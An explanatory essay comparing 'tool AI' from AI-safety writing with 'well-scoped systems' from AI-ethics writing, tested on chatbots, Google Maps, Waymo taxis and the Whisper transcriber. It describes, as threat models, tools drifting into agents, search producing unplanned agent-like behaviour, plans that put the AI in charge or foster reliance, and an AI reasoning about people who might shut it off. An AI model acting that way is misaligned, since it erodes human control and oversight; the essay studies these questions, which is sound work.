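# Tool AI and well-scoped AI systems: do safety and ethics proposals mean the same thing?

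## What tool AI and well-scoped systems are

Tool AI and well-scoped systems are two proposals for what developers should build instead of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for machines that match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Tool AI is AI meant to stay an instrument under human control. Most versions limit how much it acts on its own, and some allow it to be general-purpose. A well-scoped system has a defined task, context and set of users, and its developers choose and document its data for that purpose. Tool AI comes up mostly in writing on AI safety, and well-scoped systems mostly in writing on AI ethics.

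The two proposals seem to disagree about a chatbot that answers any question but takes no actions, such as sending emails or moving money. It looks like a tool because it leaves every decision to the person reading its answers. But by the standard of scope, it looks like a system nobody should have built, because its makers trained it on whatever text they could gather, and nobody said in advance what it is for, who will use it or what counts as a right answer.

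AI safety is the field that studies how to keep powerful AI from causing large-scale harm, including by escaping human control. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, brought the word "tool" into the field's debates in 2012 with *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which argued that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that only displays its conclusions would be far safer than one that acts on them. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, returned to the idea in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which proposes powerful tools that extend what people can do and stay under their control.

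AI ethics has focused on injustice and existing harms, such as biased decisions about loans or jobs. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who both work in this field, trace the pursuit of AGI back to eugenics in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They end the paper by urging researchers to work on "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols". The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in its summary of the paper, describes this as a call for "well-defined and well-scoped systems".

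Both proposals now come with a demand to drop AGI as a goal. Karnofsky made no such demand. He thought a "tool-AGI" was possible and would be very useful, and *Tool AI*, a glossary entry on LessWrong, the forum where he published, still says the term generally refers to AGI. Those who do want to drop the goal also mean different things by AGI. Aguirre means a single system with high autonomy, generality and capability, whereas Gebru and Torres write of "a presumably all-knowing system". *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) finds no agreed definition of AGI and cautions that sceptics may assume their target is more uniform than it is.

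They share a suspicion that the vagueness of "AGI" suits the companies. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how firms like OpenAI revived the term in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, cite a reported agreement under which OpenAI counts as having reached AGI only when its systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Aguirre finds the same agreement just as telling, but gives the figure as revenue, not profits.

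### The vocabulary

Autonomy is how far a system chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding each step. An email program that reads the inbox, answers messages and deletes them has much more autonomy than one that drafts replies for someone to check. Generality is how wide a range of tasks one system can do. Capability, which Aguirre calls "intelligence", is how well the system does those tasks compared with people. A system can be high in one of these properties and low in another. For example, a chess program that beats every grandmaster is extremely capable but has almost no generality.

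An agent pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, in the world or on a computer. An agent asked to book a holiday searches for flights, compares them, fills in the form and pays. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives controlling computers as its example of what general-purpose agents do. An agent can also be narrow, like a Go program that picks its own moves but can do nothing else.

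Developers train a general-purpose model on broad data and offer it for many uses they did not list in advance. The same model may help one person with a lease and another with a spreadsheet. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) contrasts such AI with narrow AI, which learns one specific task. It also distinguishes general-purpose AI from AGI, since several existing systems are already general-purpose. The report's definition of general-purpose AI includes AI that does a wide range of distinct tasks within a single domain, such as structural biology.

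Training data are the examples a model learns from. A spam filter learns from emails that people have marked as junk, and anyone can look through them. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Hendrix (2025) in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* that large models usually learn from a mixture of newspapers, blog posts, fan fiction about a boy band, and pictures of cats. She said developers call the result "general" without having looked at what is in it, and then cannot make reasonable predictions about how the system will behave.

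An operating domain is the stated set of conditions under which a system's designers expect it to work and have tested it. For example, a robot lawnmower's manual gives the steepest slope it can handle. The nearest phrase in the ethics literature is "standard operating conditions". According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, Gebru and Torres argue that testers can hardly check a system under such conditions if its makers advertise it as working in any environment.

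### Three tests

Karnofsky separates tools from agents by what a program does after a calculation. Both kinds work out which action would score best on some measure, given the data they have. A tool then explains the result to its user, and an agent carries it out. As a checklist:

- The system works out options and displays them.
- A person takes the action.

Aguirre's test has room for systems that act, so long as they lack something else:

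- The system does not combine high autonomy, high generality and high capability.
- People keep meaningful control over it, and the control is stronger where the system is more capable.

The scope test brings together what the ethics writers ask for. The makers have specified:

- the task;
- the expected relation of input to output;
- the users;
- the context of use;
- the data.

Karnofsky's and Aguirre's tests concern what a system may do or become. An inspector could largely settle them by examining the system's permissions, its abilities and how people can stop it. The scope test concerns how the makers specified and built the system, so an inspector needs records to apply it. Engineers can quickly turn an agent into a tool by removing its ability to send, buy or delete, but that won't help anyone find out what the model learned from. Likewise, a system with good records may still be able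 to act alone.

A technique from the safety literature shows how far the tests can diverge even on a narrow system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests limiting an agent by narrowing its intelligence, either through training on a limited dataset for a specific task or through "distilling" it from a generalist model, that is, using the large model to train a smaller one. Both routes could lead to a system that does one job and passes Aguirre's test. Only the limited dataset clearly satisfies the last item of the scope test. A distilled system inherits its behaviour from a model whose data nobody may have examined. (That verdict is an inference; the paper does not discuss scope in the ethics writers' sense.)

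Some safety writers do want narrow systems, for their own reasons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky criticised, considers an AI trained only to think about medicine and physics. MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025) treats each thing such an AI needs to know as a "safety burden". The aim would be to keep the AI from becoming general enough to work out game theory and programming and to think about outsiders who might shut it off. MIRI is concerned with loss of control and hardly discusses whether anyone can test the product against a specification.

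The engineering case for narrowness is closer to the ethics writers' case. System safety engineers look for hazards in the whole arrangement of people, software and procedures. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), written from this perspective, claims in the heading of its conclusion that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is an oxymoron. It concludes that for many safety-critical uses, it may make more sense to build simpler models that engineers can analyse. A hospital that followed this advice might buy similar software to one that followed MIRI's. But the engineers should be much more worried than Karnofsky about a general chatbot that never acts.

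### Specific goals or narrow systems?

A critic of AGI is not necessarily an advocate of narrow AI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, sixteen researchers writing for a 2025 machine-learning conference, argue at length against AGI but do not ask for narrow systems.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to how the field chooses its goals, and they name six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. People wrongly believe they agree on what AGI is, and the vagueness leads to experiments that could not prove a claim wrong. Definitions present political and ethical choices as technical ones. Incentives and luck push a goal forward whatever its merits, while affected communities and whole disciplines have no say in it. The sixth trap, "generality debt", bears most directly on scope, because researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it should do. They count eight meanings of generality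 in machine learning, including variety of tasks, variety of data and success on unseen data, and object that most papers never specify which one applies.

In place of AGI, they ask researchers to describe their scientific, engineering and societal goals in highly specific terms. They also ask the field to pursue many goals by many routes, for instance by spreading computing power more evenly across them, and to let more communities and disciplines help set those goals, including end users and the people who label data. If the field insists on a single overarching aim, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings.

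None of this rules out a general-purpose model. A laboratory that committed itself to a specific goal, such as better reading aids for blind students, would satisfy the first recommendation even if it used the most general model on the market. The paper also asks which types of generality merit pursuit, a question that makes little sense unless some might. It concedes that a better definition of AGI could avoid some of the traps, but rejects that course because a single unifying vision conflicts with having many goals, and because the word now carries hype however carefully anyone defines it.

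Mitchell, one of the sixteen, comes closer to the scope test when she speaks for herself. In the interview with Hendrix, she advised policymakers to ask what the technology should be useful for, "specifically", and what developers must demonstrate for each use. She also wants developers to decide what belongs in the training data before they train. These are demands on systems, but her co-authors do not necessarily share them, and the paper alone does not justify a judgment against a general system.

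### The divide between the two fields

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers, split almost evenly between AI safety and AI ethics. The ethics papers focus on injustice and tangible harm, while the safety papers tend to anticipate risks from what AI systems can do and look for ways to reduce them. Both raise concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Their language has also grown more similar over the years, with safety moving towards ethics, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that AI writing tools may explain some of the recent change.

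They describe four ways in which the camps deal with each other: open confrontation, refusal to engage, polite coexistence on separate tracks, and "critical bridging", which means mapping disagreements while working together on shared problems. They favour bridging, starting with problems and leaving worldviews for later. Tool AI and scope look like a natural candidate for bridging, since both address the problem of what to build.

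However, the survey cannot show how those two answers relate. It draws its ethics papers from two conferences, so it leaves out *First Monday*, the journal that published Gebru and Torres. It also excludes blog posts from its safety literature, although the idea of tool AI began in a blog post.

### How to judge a case

Few authors have compared tool AI with well-scoped systems directly, so the comparison has to rely on particular cases. The eight below include both working systems and proposals, and each is judged by all three tests. A verdict is attributed to an author only if that author judged the system, or its kind, in print. Other verdicts are inferred from the author's stated criteria and labeled as inferences.

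The chatbot shows why the label matters. It appears to pass Karnofsky's test, though this is an inference, because he wrote a decade before such products existed. He wanted a general system in tool form, so a chatbot's wide range of uses doesn't disqualify it. But he also expected a tool to show its user the alternatives and their likely outcomes, and a chatbot's fluent paragraph may include neither.

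In March 2025, Aguirre called the general assistants of the preceding years "tool-like" because they generally took no actions by themselves. He thought this was largely because they were not yet good enough for anyone to trust them with complex actions, and he saw companies already turning towards agents. His glossary sets a stricter standard than the rest of his text, requiring "guaranteed control" of Tool AI. Chatbots don't meet that definition if, as he holds, general-purpose systems as developers now make them are unpredictable even in the kinds of things they do.

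The chatbot fails every item of the scope test, though this is again an inference from Gebru and Torres's criteria and Mitchell's remarks on data. A city could partly fix this by offering the chatbot only to tenants, limiting it to questions about local housing law, and testing it against a lawyer's list of correct answers, but the training data would stay the same.

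## Google Maps and the driverless taxi

Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which plans a route and leaves the driving to the user. Waymo's driverless taxis also plan a route, but then they drive it. Because the two systems do such similar jobs, comparing them makes it easy to see what changes when a system acts on its own conclusions.

### How Maps finds a route

Karnofsky published his argument on 11 May 2012, as the second of three main objections to the Singularity Institute, a charity that people had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate. The Institute expected an AGI to have a "utility function", a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, and to act to make that number as high as possible. Its researchers wanted to find a utility function that would be good for people before anyone switched on such a machine. Karnofsky thought the machine would be extremely dangerous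 even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the work. He also thought the Institute had overlooked how ordinary software behaves.

Google Maps scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one in a form the user can easily follow. The driver can print the route, send it to a friend, or change a setting to get a different one, but Maps does not control the car in any of these cases.

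A year earlier Karnofsky had written this out as a few lines of code, in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype and supported the Institute. In the code that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discuss, the program does the following:

- It turns the user's request into a scoring rule.
- It goes through the possible actions and predicts the outcome of each from a fixed body of data.
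- It scores each outcome and keeps the action with the best score so far.
- It reports the winning action to the user, with its likely consequences.

Let D be the data, f(a, D) the predicted outcome of action a, and U the scoring rule. The program searches for the action a* that maximizes U(f(a, D)). An agent could run the same search, and only the last line of its code would differ.

When Karnofsky says Maps has no utility to maximise, he is talking about the program as a whole. The search does maximise a score, but only within a calculation over a list of routes, which ends when the program has found the best one. Nothing then directs the program to bring about a world in which the score is high, so it does nothing to make the driver follow the route rather than take the bus or stay at home. Karnofsky grants that an observer could fit a utility function to what Maps does, as one can to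 any behaviour, but no such function drives the program. He calls it a category error to describe a program like this as "wanting" anything.

His case for safety rests on this point. A route planner that tried to maximise the number of drivers who took its advice would have an incentive to hide a toll or exaggerate a traffic jam on the other road. Maps, as Karnofsky describes it, has no such incentive. It may misread a request and put the wrong route first, so users have to watch for mistakes but not for deceit.

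He believed that nearly all software worked like this or could easily be made to. He considered Watson, the IBM program that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, to be in "agent mode" when it spoke its answers. It could instead have listed its top candidates on a screen with a score beside each. If programmers can separate the step that finds the best action from the step that carries it out, they can replace the second step with a display of the first step's results.

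### Tools and oracles

Safety writers already called an AI that only answers questions an "oracle", but Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an oracle. In most of the discussions he had seen, an oracle was an agent with its own goals, and its builders restricted it to answering questions and hoped the confinement would hold. He also described a second kind of oracle, with a utility function so well designed that it would want to answer helpfully. He expected that function to be about as hard to write as one for an unconfined agent. A tool would have no drives, so it would not need to be confined or made benevolent.

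Writers never used these terms this consistently. In 2011 Karnofsky told Tallinn that he thought of his Maps-style AGI as "a form of Oracle". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these debates to a wide audience, uses "oracle" for any AI that only answers questions. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom's oracle may be a tool without goals or an agent that can act only through its answers. He counts a pocket calculator as a narrow oracle that is already superhuman.

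The distinction matters because the two kinds of oracle look the same from outside. Both display an answer and leave the action to a person, so both pass Karnofsky's test if it is used as a checklist. But only the tool gives the reassurance about deceit, and that reassurance depends on what happens inside the program. The engineers who built Maps wrote its search and can explain what it does. If a system learned its behaviour from examples, nobody wrote the loop, and an inspector who confirms that the system can't send emails or move money still doesn't know which kind of oracle it is.

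### From one route to any question

Maps is a narrow program, but Karnofsky proposed a "tool-AGI" that would work in the same way on any question. The user would type in a goal instead of a destination (his example in the emails with Tallinn was "become powerful"), and the program would return a set of instructions and ways to visualise the results. He thought the people and computers of 2011 could handle every function in his code except the one that predicts what will happen if someone takes a given action. He pictured that function as human-quality prediction running on much better hardware, with more data than any person could take in.

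He agreed with Tallinn that such a program would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He worried more about someone using it to take over the world than about the program itself, but he thought it would be safe with well-meaning users who let other people check what they were doing.

Tallinn suspected that the argument relied too heavily on the Google Maps example. He suggested that a Maps-style AGI must be one of two things. It could be a narrow AI, safe only because it was well below human level at something crucial, such as programming or predicting people. Or it could be an oracle in disguise, which seemed safe only because he and Karnofsky were picturing it working on a narrow problem. Karnofsky didn't fully accept either description. He argued that human powers of prediction came from millions of years of trial and error, so a program might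 match them and design astonishing weapons and medicines without being able to improve its own method of predicting. But he offered this as a possibility, and it doesn't answer Tallinn's main complaint that people's safe use of a route planner is weak evidence about the safety of a planner for everything.

The scope test shows the same gap. Maps would pass most of it because the task is to get from one place to another, the input and output are clear, and anyone can check a route by driving it. Whether the data pass depends on Google's records. The tool-AGI would fail for the same reasons as a general chatbot. Both results are inferences from the ethics writers' criteria. Karnofsky himself judges that both systems pass his test. Maps would also pass Aguirre's test because it has little autonomy or generality. The tool-AGI might pass too, since it would lack autonomy, provided people could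 keep control of something so capable.

### Trouble inside the tool

Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, read a draft of Karnofsky's post and conceded that the Institute had not written a clear answer to his point about tools. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, soon tried to write one in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argues that a machine that shows you plans instead of carrying them out is easy to describe in English but very hard to specify in mathematics.

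He begins with the search. A real route planner can't score every possible route, so it uses a method such as A*, which explores the most promising partial routes first, based on an estimate of the distance left. Faster versions guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best one. The answer therefore depends on the program's shortcuts as well as on the scoring rule. On a road map, the difference may be a few minutes. But even for the Rubik's Cube, where anyone can score a solution by counting its moves, researchers needed about thirty years to produce an algorithm that solves every position in at most twenty moves. A general planner that beat people at problems like this would have to do original computer science and write new programs, which is far more than looping over a fixed list of actions.

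Displaying the plan to the user is another problem. A chess computer can tell you that you will lose unless you move a pawn, but its full reason is a tree of billions of positions. Designers could address this by scoring plans higher when people understand them, but the program would then be choosing its words for their effect on the reader, which tool mode is supposed to rule out. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from one of Karnofsky's readers on LessWrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is certain and close, and the patient despairs and dies by suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

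Karnofsky answered in the comments with a more definite design. He started from AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, and supposed that someone could build a workable approximation. The program would compute the best policy and print it by a fixed procedure with no goal of its own. It would answer questions about the policy's effects but contain no instructions for carrying out the policy. People would study the output, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, carry it out by other means, and automate more only after many good results. He thought such experiments would teach people more than a theory developed before any AGI existed.

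Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its own future sensory input. It might internally represent the world as atoms, as quantum fields or in terms nobody has thought of, so a fixed printing procedure couldn't reliably produce a warning that the policy will hurt people. Karnofsky's plan needs output that people can read, and nobody knew how to get that from AIXI.

These objections barely apply to Maps. Its engineers built it from roads, junctions and travel times, so it answers in terms drivers already use. Nearly every difficulty in Yudkowsky's reply comes from making the tool general. An ethics writer might well conclude that developers should stick to systems like Maps, but Yudkowsky concluded that the world needed full-time specialists in making AGI safe, whether it was a tool or an agent.

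Bostrom's objection also concerns the search. According to the study guide SuperSummary, he argues that a tool may look safe, but a powerful internal search can discover dangerous solutions or develop agent-like behaviour that nobody planned. In the first case, the program only displays a plan, and the harm comes when a person carries it out without noticing the danger. In the second, the search software starts making and following its own plans in order to search better. The first program would pass Karnofsky's test, and the second might too if the inspector looked only at the final output.

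Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described how a tool could become an agent without any hidden motive. In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), he imagined someone asking a tool for the best plan that uses the resources they have. One of those resources is the tool itself, which may be more capable than anything else they own, so the best plan may well put the AI in charge of carrying it out. He made a similar point in *Tools versus agents*, arguing that even if the AI wants nothing for itself, the plans it rates highest will tend to keep people coming back to it. Users could still refuse to put the AI in charge, but those who have come to rely on its good advice will find this hard.

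### Why agents might win anyway

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes the fullest case that tools will lose out even if they are safer, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Half of the argument is about economics and half is about learning.

The economic half starts from Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If a person accounts for a fraction h of the time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast. As the software improves, the person takes up a larger share of the remaining time. Gwern's example is a share-trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. Improving the program can at most double the firm's trading speed, while a rival that removes the overseer doesn't face this limit.

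People can also become a source of error. In "advanced chess", human players team up with chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans mainly chose among moves the program suggested. Gwern writes that by about 2007, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. The human role has since shrunk largely to preparing openings. More generally, Gwern argues that people really want to reach their destination without driving, rather than to get good advice about the route.

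The half about learning is more ambitious. An agent can always choose to only display its answer, so it should do at least as well as a tool once it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It should do better when acting does help. Gwern then counts as "actions" many choices a program makes while it computes or learns, such as which part of a picture to look at closely, how long to spend on a hard case, or which example to study next.

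The last of these can greatly reduce the number of examples a program needs. Suppose a program has to find the point on a line where one category ends and another begins. With randomly chosen examples, the number needed to bring the error down to ε grows like 1/ε. If the program can pick its own examples, the number grows only like log(1/ε), because it can test the midpoint of the remaining segment each time and rule out half of it. For an error of one part in a thousand, that is roughly ten examples instead of a thousand.

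Gwern's example from games is AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind. It first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games, which a tool could also do. It then played against itself, reached positions missing from those games, and went from professional to superhuman strength. Gwern thinks data from human experts tend to have such gaps, because experts avoid the worst situations and so don't show how to get out of them. A tool that learned from routine use may be safe in the sense that it isn't an agent, but still do very badly when something unusual happens.

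Some of this is compatible with Karnofsky's position. He had allowed a tool to collect more data through a fixed list of safe actions, and otherwise to explain to its user what other data would be useful and why. A program that chooses which photographs to study next has no effect outside the computer. AlphaGo practised on simulated boards, and the finished program could still display its move and leave a person to play it, as it did in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, where a programmer placed the stones. But the programmer wasn't deciding anything, which shows that the second item on Karnofsky's checklist guarantees little when the person does whatever the program recommends.

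Gwern's argument from learning therefore shows more about how developers will train systems than about what they must let those systems do afterwards. The economic argument is harder to answer, because it concerns what customers will pay for. Gwern admits that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change, and notes that Eric Drexler disagreed, arguing in 2019 that narrow services would still win out economically. Before he published, Karnofsky had heard a version of the objection in which rival teams build agents to gain power over one another. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore the Institute's safety theory, so the sensible response was to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He answers the Institute well, but he also gives up the hope that tools would prevail without anyone enforcing the choice.

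Gwern also doubts that Maps is only a display. Many drivers follow its routes, and together they change the traffic that it predicts. When each driver takes the quickest road, everyone can end up slower, and residents of Los Angeles and other places have blamed navigation apps for this. Karnofsky's test doesn't catch the problem, because each driver decides freely. A specification that covered only the driver and the route would also miss it, because the people harmed may include neighbours who never opened the app.

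### The prediction after fourteen years

Karnofsky claimed that a tool-AGI was possible and that it "ought to be our default picture" of how AGI would work. By 2016 he had lost some of his confidence. He announced the change in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) and gave his reasons in a longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, the foundation he then helped to run. One reason was the rise of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. This seemed to make an effective agent easier and quicker to build than an effective tool. Reinforcement learning, and deep learning generally, also seemed to make programs much harder to understand than he had assumed. And he had expected AI researchers to reject the Institute's worries on the same grounds that he did, but found none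 of them using his distinction. He still thought the tool approach had some potential, but he saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

By 2023 chatbots could discuss almost any subject but could do little else. In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, West (2023) asked readers of a forum on effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) which side had been right. JP Addison thought both sides had been fairly wrong. Single systems had turned out more general than Karnofsky's camp expected, yet they were "extremely non-agentic", which surprised Addison because he had thought such general ability would require agency. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thought the industry was heading towards agents unless people coordinated to avoid it. He said he would count himself very wrong if, five years later, the best systems were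 still essentially autocomplete, could not carry out long series of actions without people in the loop and could not learn as they went, and if this was not because people had coordinated to slow progress.

Kokotajlo's deadline is April 2028, but the second of those conditions has already failed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, describes giving a job to Claude, a model made by Anthropic, which he co-founded, and checking on it occasionally while he wrote an essay. In less than an hour, Claude mapped his website and copied its contents, downloaded the software it needed, built a system for searching his writing by meaning, and gave it an interface he could use on his own computer. He writes that Claude could do the separate steps the year before but couldn't chain them together. Clark has an obvious interest in agents, and this is one anecdote, but it describes the kind of work Kokotajlo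 had in mind, and by 2026 the leading developers were all selling models that do it.

So Karnofsky was wrong about the default but closer to right about what was possible, because very general systems that only answered questions existed for several years before capable general agents. The step from those systems to agents was much as Tallinn had described it in 2011, when he asked whether it would be trivial to turn the Maps-style AGI into an agent by adding a "main loop", a short program that repeatedly queries the predictor for the next action and carries it out. Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely." Today's agents work in roughly this way, with a loop that passes a language model's output to other software and feeds back the results. The loop is also easy to remove, which supports Karnofsky's claim that programmers can separate working out an action from executing it,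 but hardly anyone who is paying for the work to get done wants to remove it.

None of this refutes the claim that tools are safer. Karnofsky's critics predicted that people would build agents despite the danger. If they are right, a safety policy based on tools needs rules or agreements to enforce it. Aguirre reaches a similar conclusion when he proposes limits on systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability.

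### A car that drives the route

Driving was an early example in this dispute. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2012 that AI programmers were generally more interested in making self-driving cars possible than in "just" making Google Maps. He added that most software already acts without asking, as when a car adjusts the fuel mix or corrects a skid without requesting permission. Karnofsky had written to Tallinn that Maps doesn't drive your car unless you manage to hook the car up to it, which was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

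Fifteen years later, Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week. The passenger chooses a destination, and the software chooses the route, the speed and every turn. By Karnofsky's test the taxi is an agent, because it executes the action it has worked out. He wasn't writing about Waymo, so this is an inference, but his remark about hooking up the car leaves little doubt that it is right.

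However, his reasons for preferring tools hardly apply to a driverless taxi. He feared an extremely intelligent machine that pursued a goal across the whole world, whereas a taxi only plans its way through traffic. He wrote that conventional wisdom is not to let a computer act in the world until one is very sure it will do its job helpfully. In discussing data collection, he was willing to give a tool more autonomy step by step, one domain at a time, as experiments showed that it worked. A driverless car with a long record on particular streets might meet both conditions and still not be a tool.

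Aguirre's test appears to allow the taxi, though this is again an inference. The taxi is highly autonomous and very capable at driving, but it can do almost nothing else. It is less clear that the taxi meets the second half of his test, meaningful human control, and events in November 2026 added to the doubt.

### The edge of the domain

At first sight, the taxi does well on the scope test. Its task is to carry passengers between two points, and its operating domain consists of particular kinds of road in particular places. According to the company's list in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), Waymo operated in 13 areas and had let its cars use freeways in five: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Few AI products come with such a clear statement of where they are supposed to work. The safety engineer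 Heidy Khlaaf would like other AI systems to have operating domains too.

Waymo's safety record within that domain is strong. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes the company's figure of 841 fewer such crashes. Together, these figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

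Waymo has an interest in presenting its cars well, but a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, also found that they crash less often than human drivers. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. The 68% figure is not directly comparable with Waymo's, because Waymo's covers only crashes that caused injuries.

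The average hides large differences between cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) breaks down the Institute's results by city. The cars' crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as the exception to the otherwise good results. A specification that says only that the cars work in American cities omits these differences, which a passenger or a regulator would want to know about.

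Waymo's cars had more serious trouble on freeways. Sataua reports that several drove into a construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. On 11 November 2026 California called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, issued the ban. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year.

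This is consistent with the crash statistics, because driverless cars can be much safer than human drivers over hundreds of millions of miles and still handle one uncommon situation badly. Gwern's point about routine data suggests why. Ordinary driving supplies many examples of lanes and junctions but very few of a police car deliberately blocking the road.

How the incident bears on the scope test depends on whether Waymo's operating domain included freeways with construction on them. If it did, the cars failed at a task their makers had said they could do. If it didn't, the cars should have recognised that they were leaving the domain, but they drove on. A list of approved roads can't establish whether a car is within its domain, because conditions on a listed road can change overnight. The taxi therefore passes the scope test on paper, but in practice it passes only to the extent that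 it can detect when it is about to leave its domain and stop safely. This is an inference from the ethics writers' criteria, but it is close to what Gebru and Torres mean when they ask for tests under standard operating conditions.

Google Maps also sends people towards closed roads, but the driver sees the cones and turns round. A tool can work with a rough specification because its user supplies judgement in cases the specification doesn't cover, at least while the user is still paying attention (Gwern's example of people losing their skills is drivers following GPS directions). In a driverless taxi, the makers have to supply that judgement. The same task therefore needs a far more careful specification when an agent does it.

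The patrol cars also bear on Aguirre's second condition. Officers at the scene were trying to control the traffic, and at least one car tried to get past them. Control from further away worked better, since the state could issue an order and the company could apply it to every car. Waymo had expanded one kind of road and one city at a time, which helped because California could bar the taxis from freeways and leave them running on city streets.

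## Whisper in the hospital

Whisper is a speech recognition and translation model that OpenAI released in September 2022. It covers 99 languages, and doctors use it to transcribe their conversations with patients, often inside AI scribes, products that turn the transcript into a clinical note. Its task looks even easier to specify than the taxi's, since it only has to write down what people said, but it sometimes adds text that nobody spoke. In an Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2024), more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers described Whisper making up passages and whole sentences.

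Gebru uses Whisper to show what goes wrong when developers replace specific tools with one large model. She and Torres also argue that nobody can test a system for safety unless it has a defined task. Whisper is an awkward example for that argument, because researchers tested it on such a task and found out how often it invents text.

### How a transcriber makes up a sentence

Older recognisers combined two models. One matched sounds to words, and the other estimated which words were likely to occur together. Whisper does both jobs in a single network. Its first half, the encoder, converts a stretch of audio into numbers. Its second half, the decoder, writes the transcript piece by piece. At each step it estimates how likely every possible next piece of text is, given the audio and whatever it has already written. If x is the audio, the probability of a transcript with three pieces is:

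P(y1, y2, y3 | x) = P(y1 | x) × P(y2 | y1, x) × P(y3 | y1, y2, x)

When someone speaks clearly, the audio almost determines the next piece of text. During a pause, or over the hum of a machine, the audio provides little information, so the next piece depends mostly on the text so far and on what usually followed such text in the training data. The decoder stops when it predicts that the transcript has ended, but it may not predict this during silence.

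*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a recording that contains only the words "pick the bread and peanut butter". On each of two runs, Whisper added an instruction that would be a sensible way to continue a recipe. One was to combine softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and the other was about dipping sticks in egg wash.

Whisper also interrupted its transcripts of two retellings of Cinderella with phrases thanking the audience for watching. Koenecke and colleagues connect such phrases with press reports that OpenAI had used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos for training GPT-4. Those reports concern GPT-4's training data, so they are only indirect evidence about Whisper's own, but YouTube videos seem the most likely source of the phrases.

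### The 2023 tests

The recordings came from AphasiaBank, a research collection of interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a comparison group without it. The 437 participants talked about their lives, retold fairy tales or described pictures. Koenecke and colleagues cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 clips of about one sentence each and ran them through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. They then hand-checked the clips where the two runs differed by several words and Whisper's transcript was longer than the human transcriber's.

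The researchers found invented text for 187 clips, or 1.4% of the total. Whisper produced 312 faulty transcripts of these clips over the two runs, and 38% of those contained something the researchers considered harmful. Some included descriptions of violence, some included invented names, family relationships or illnesses, and some included text that sounded like a YouTuber or newscaster. In one clip, a speaker says that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper adds a "terror knife" and a number of killings. The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed any invented text that was the same in both runs.

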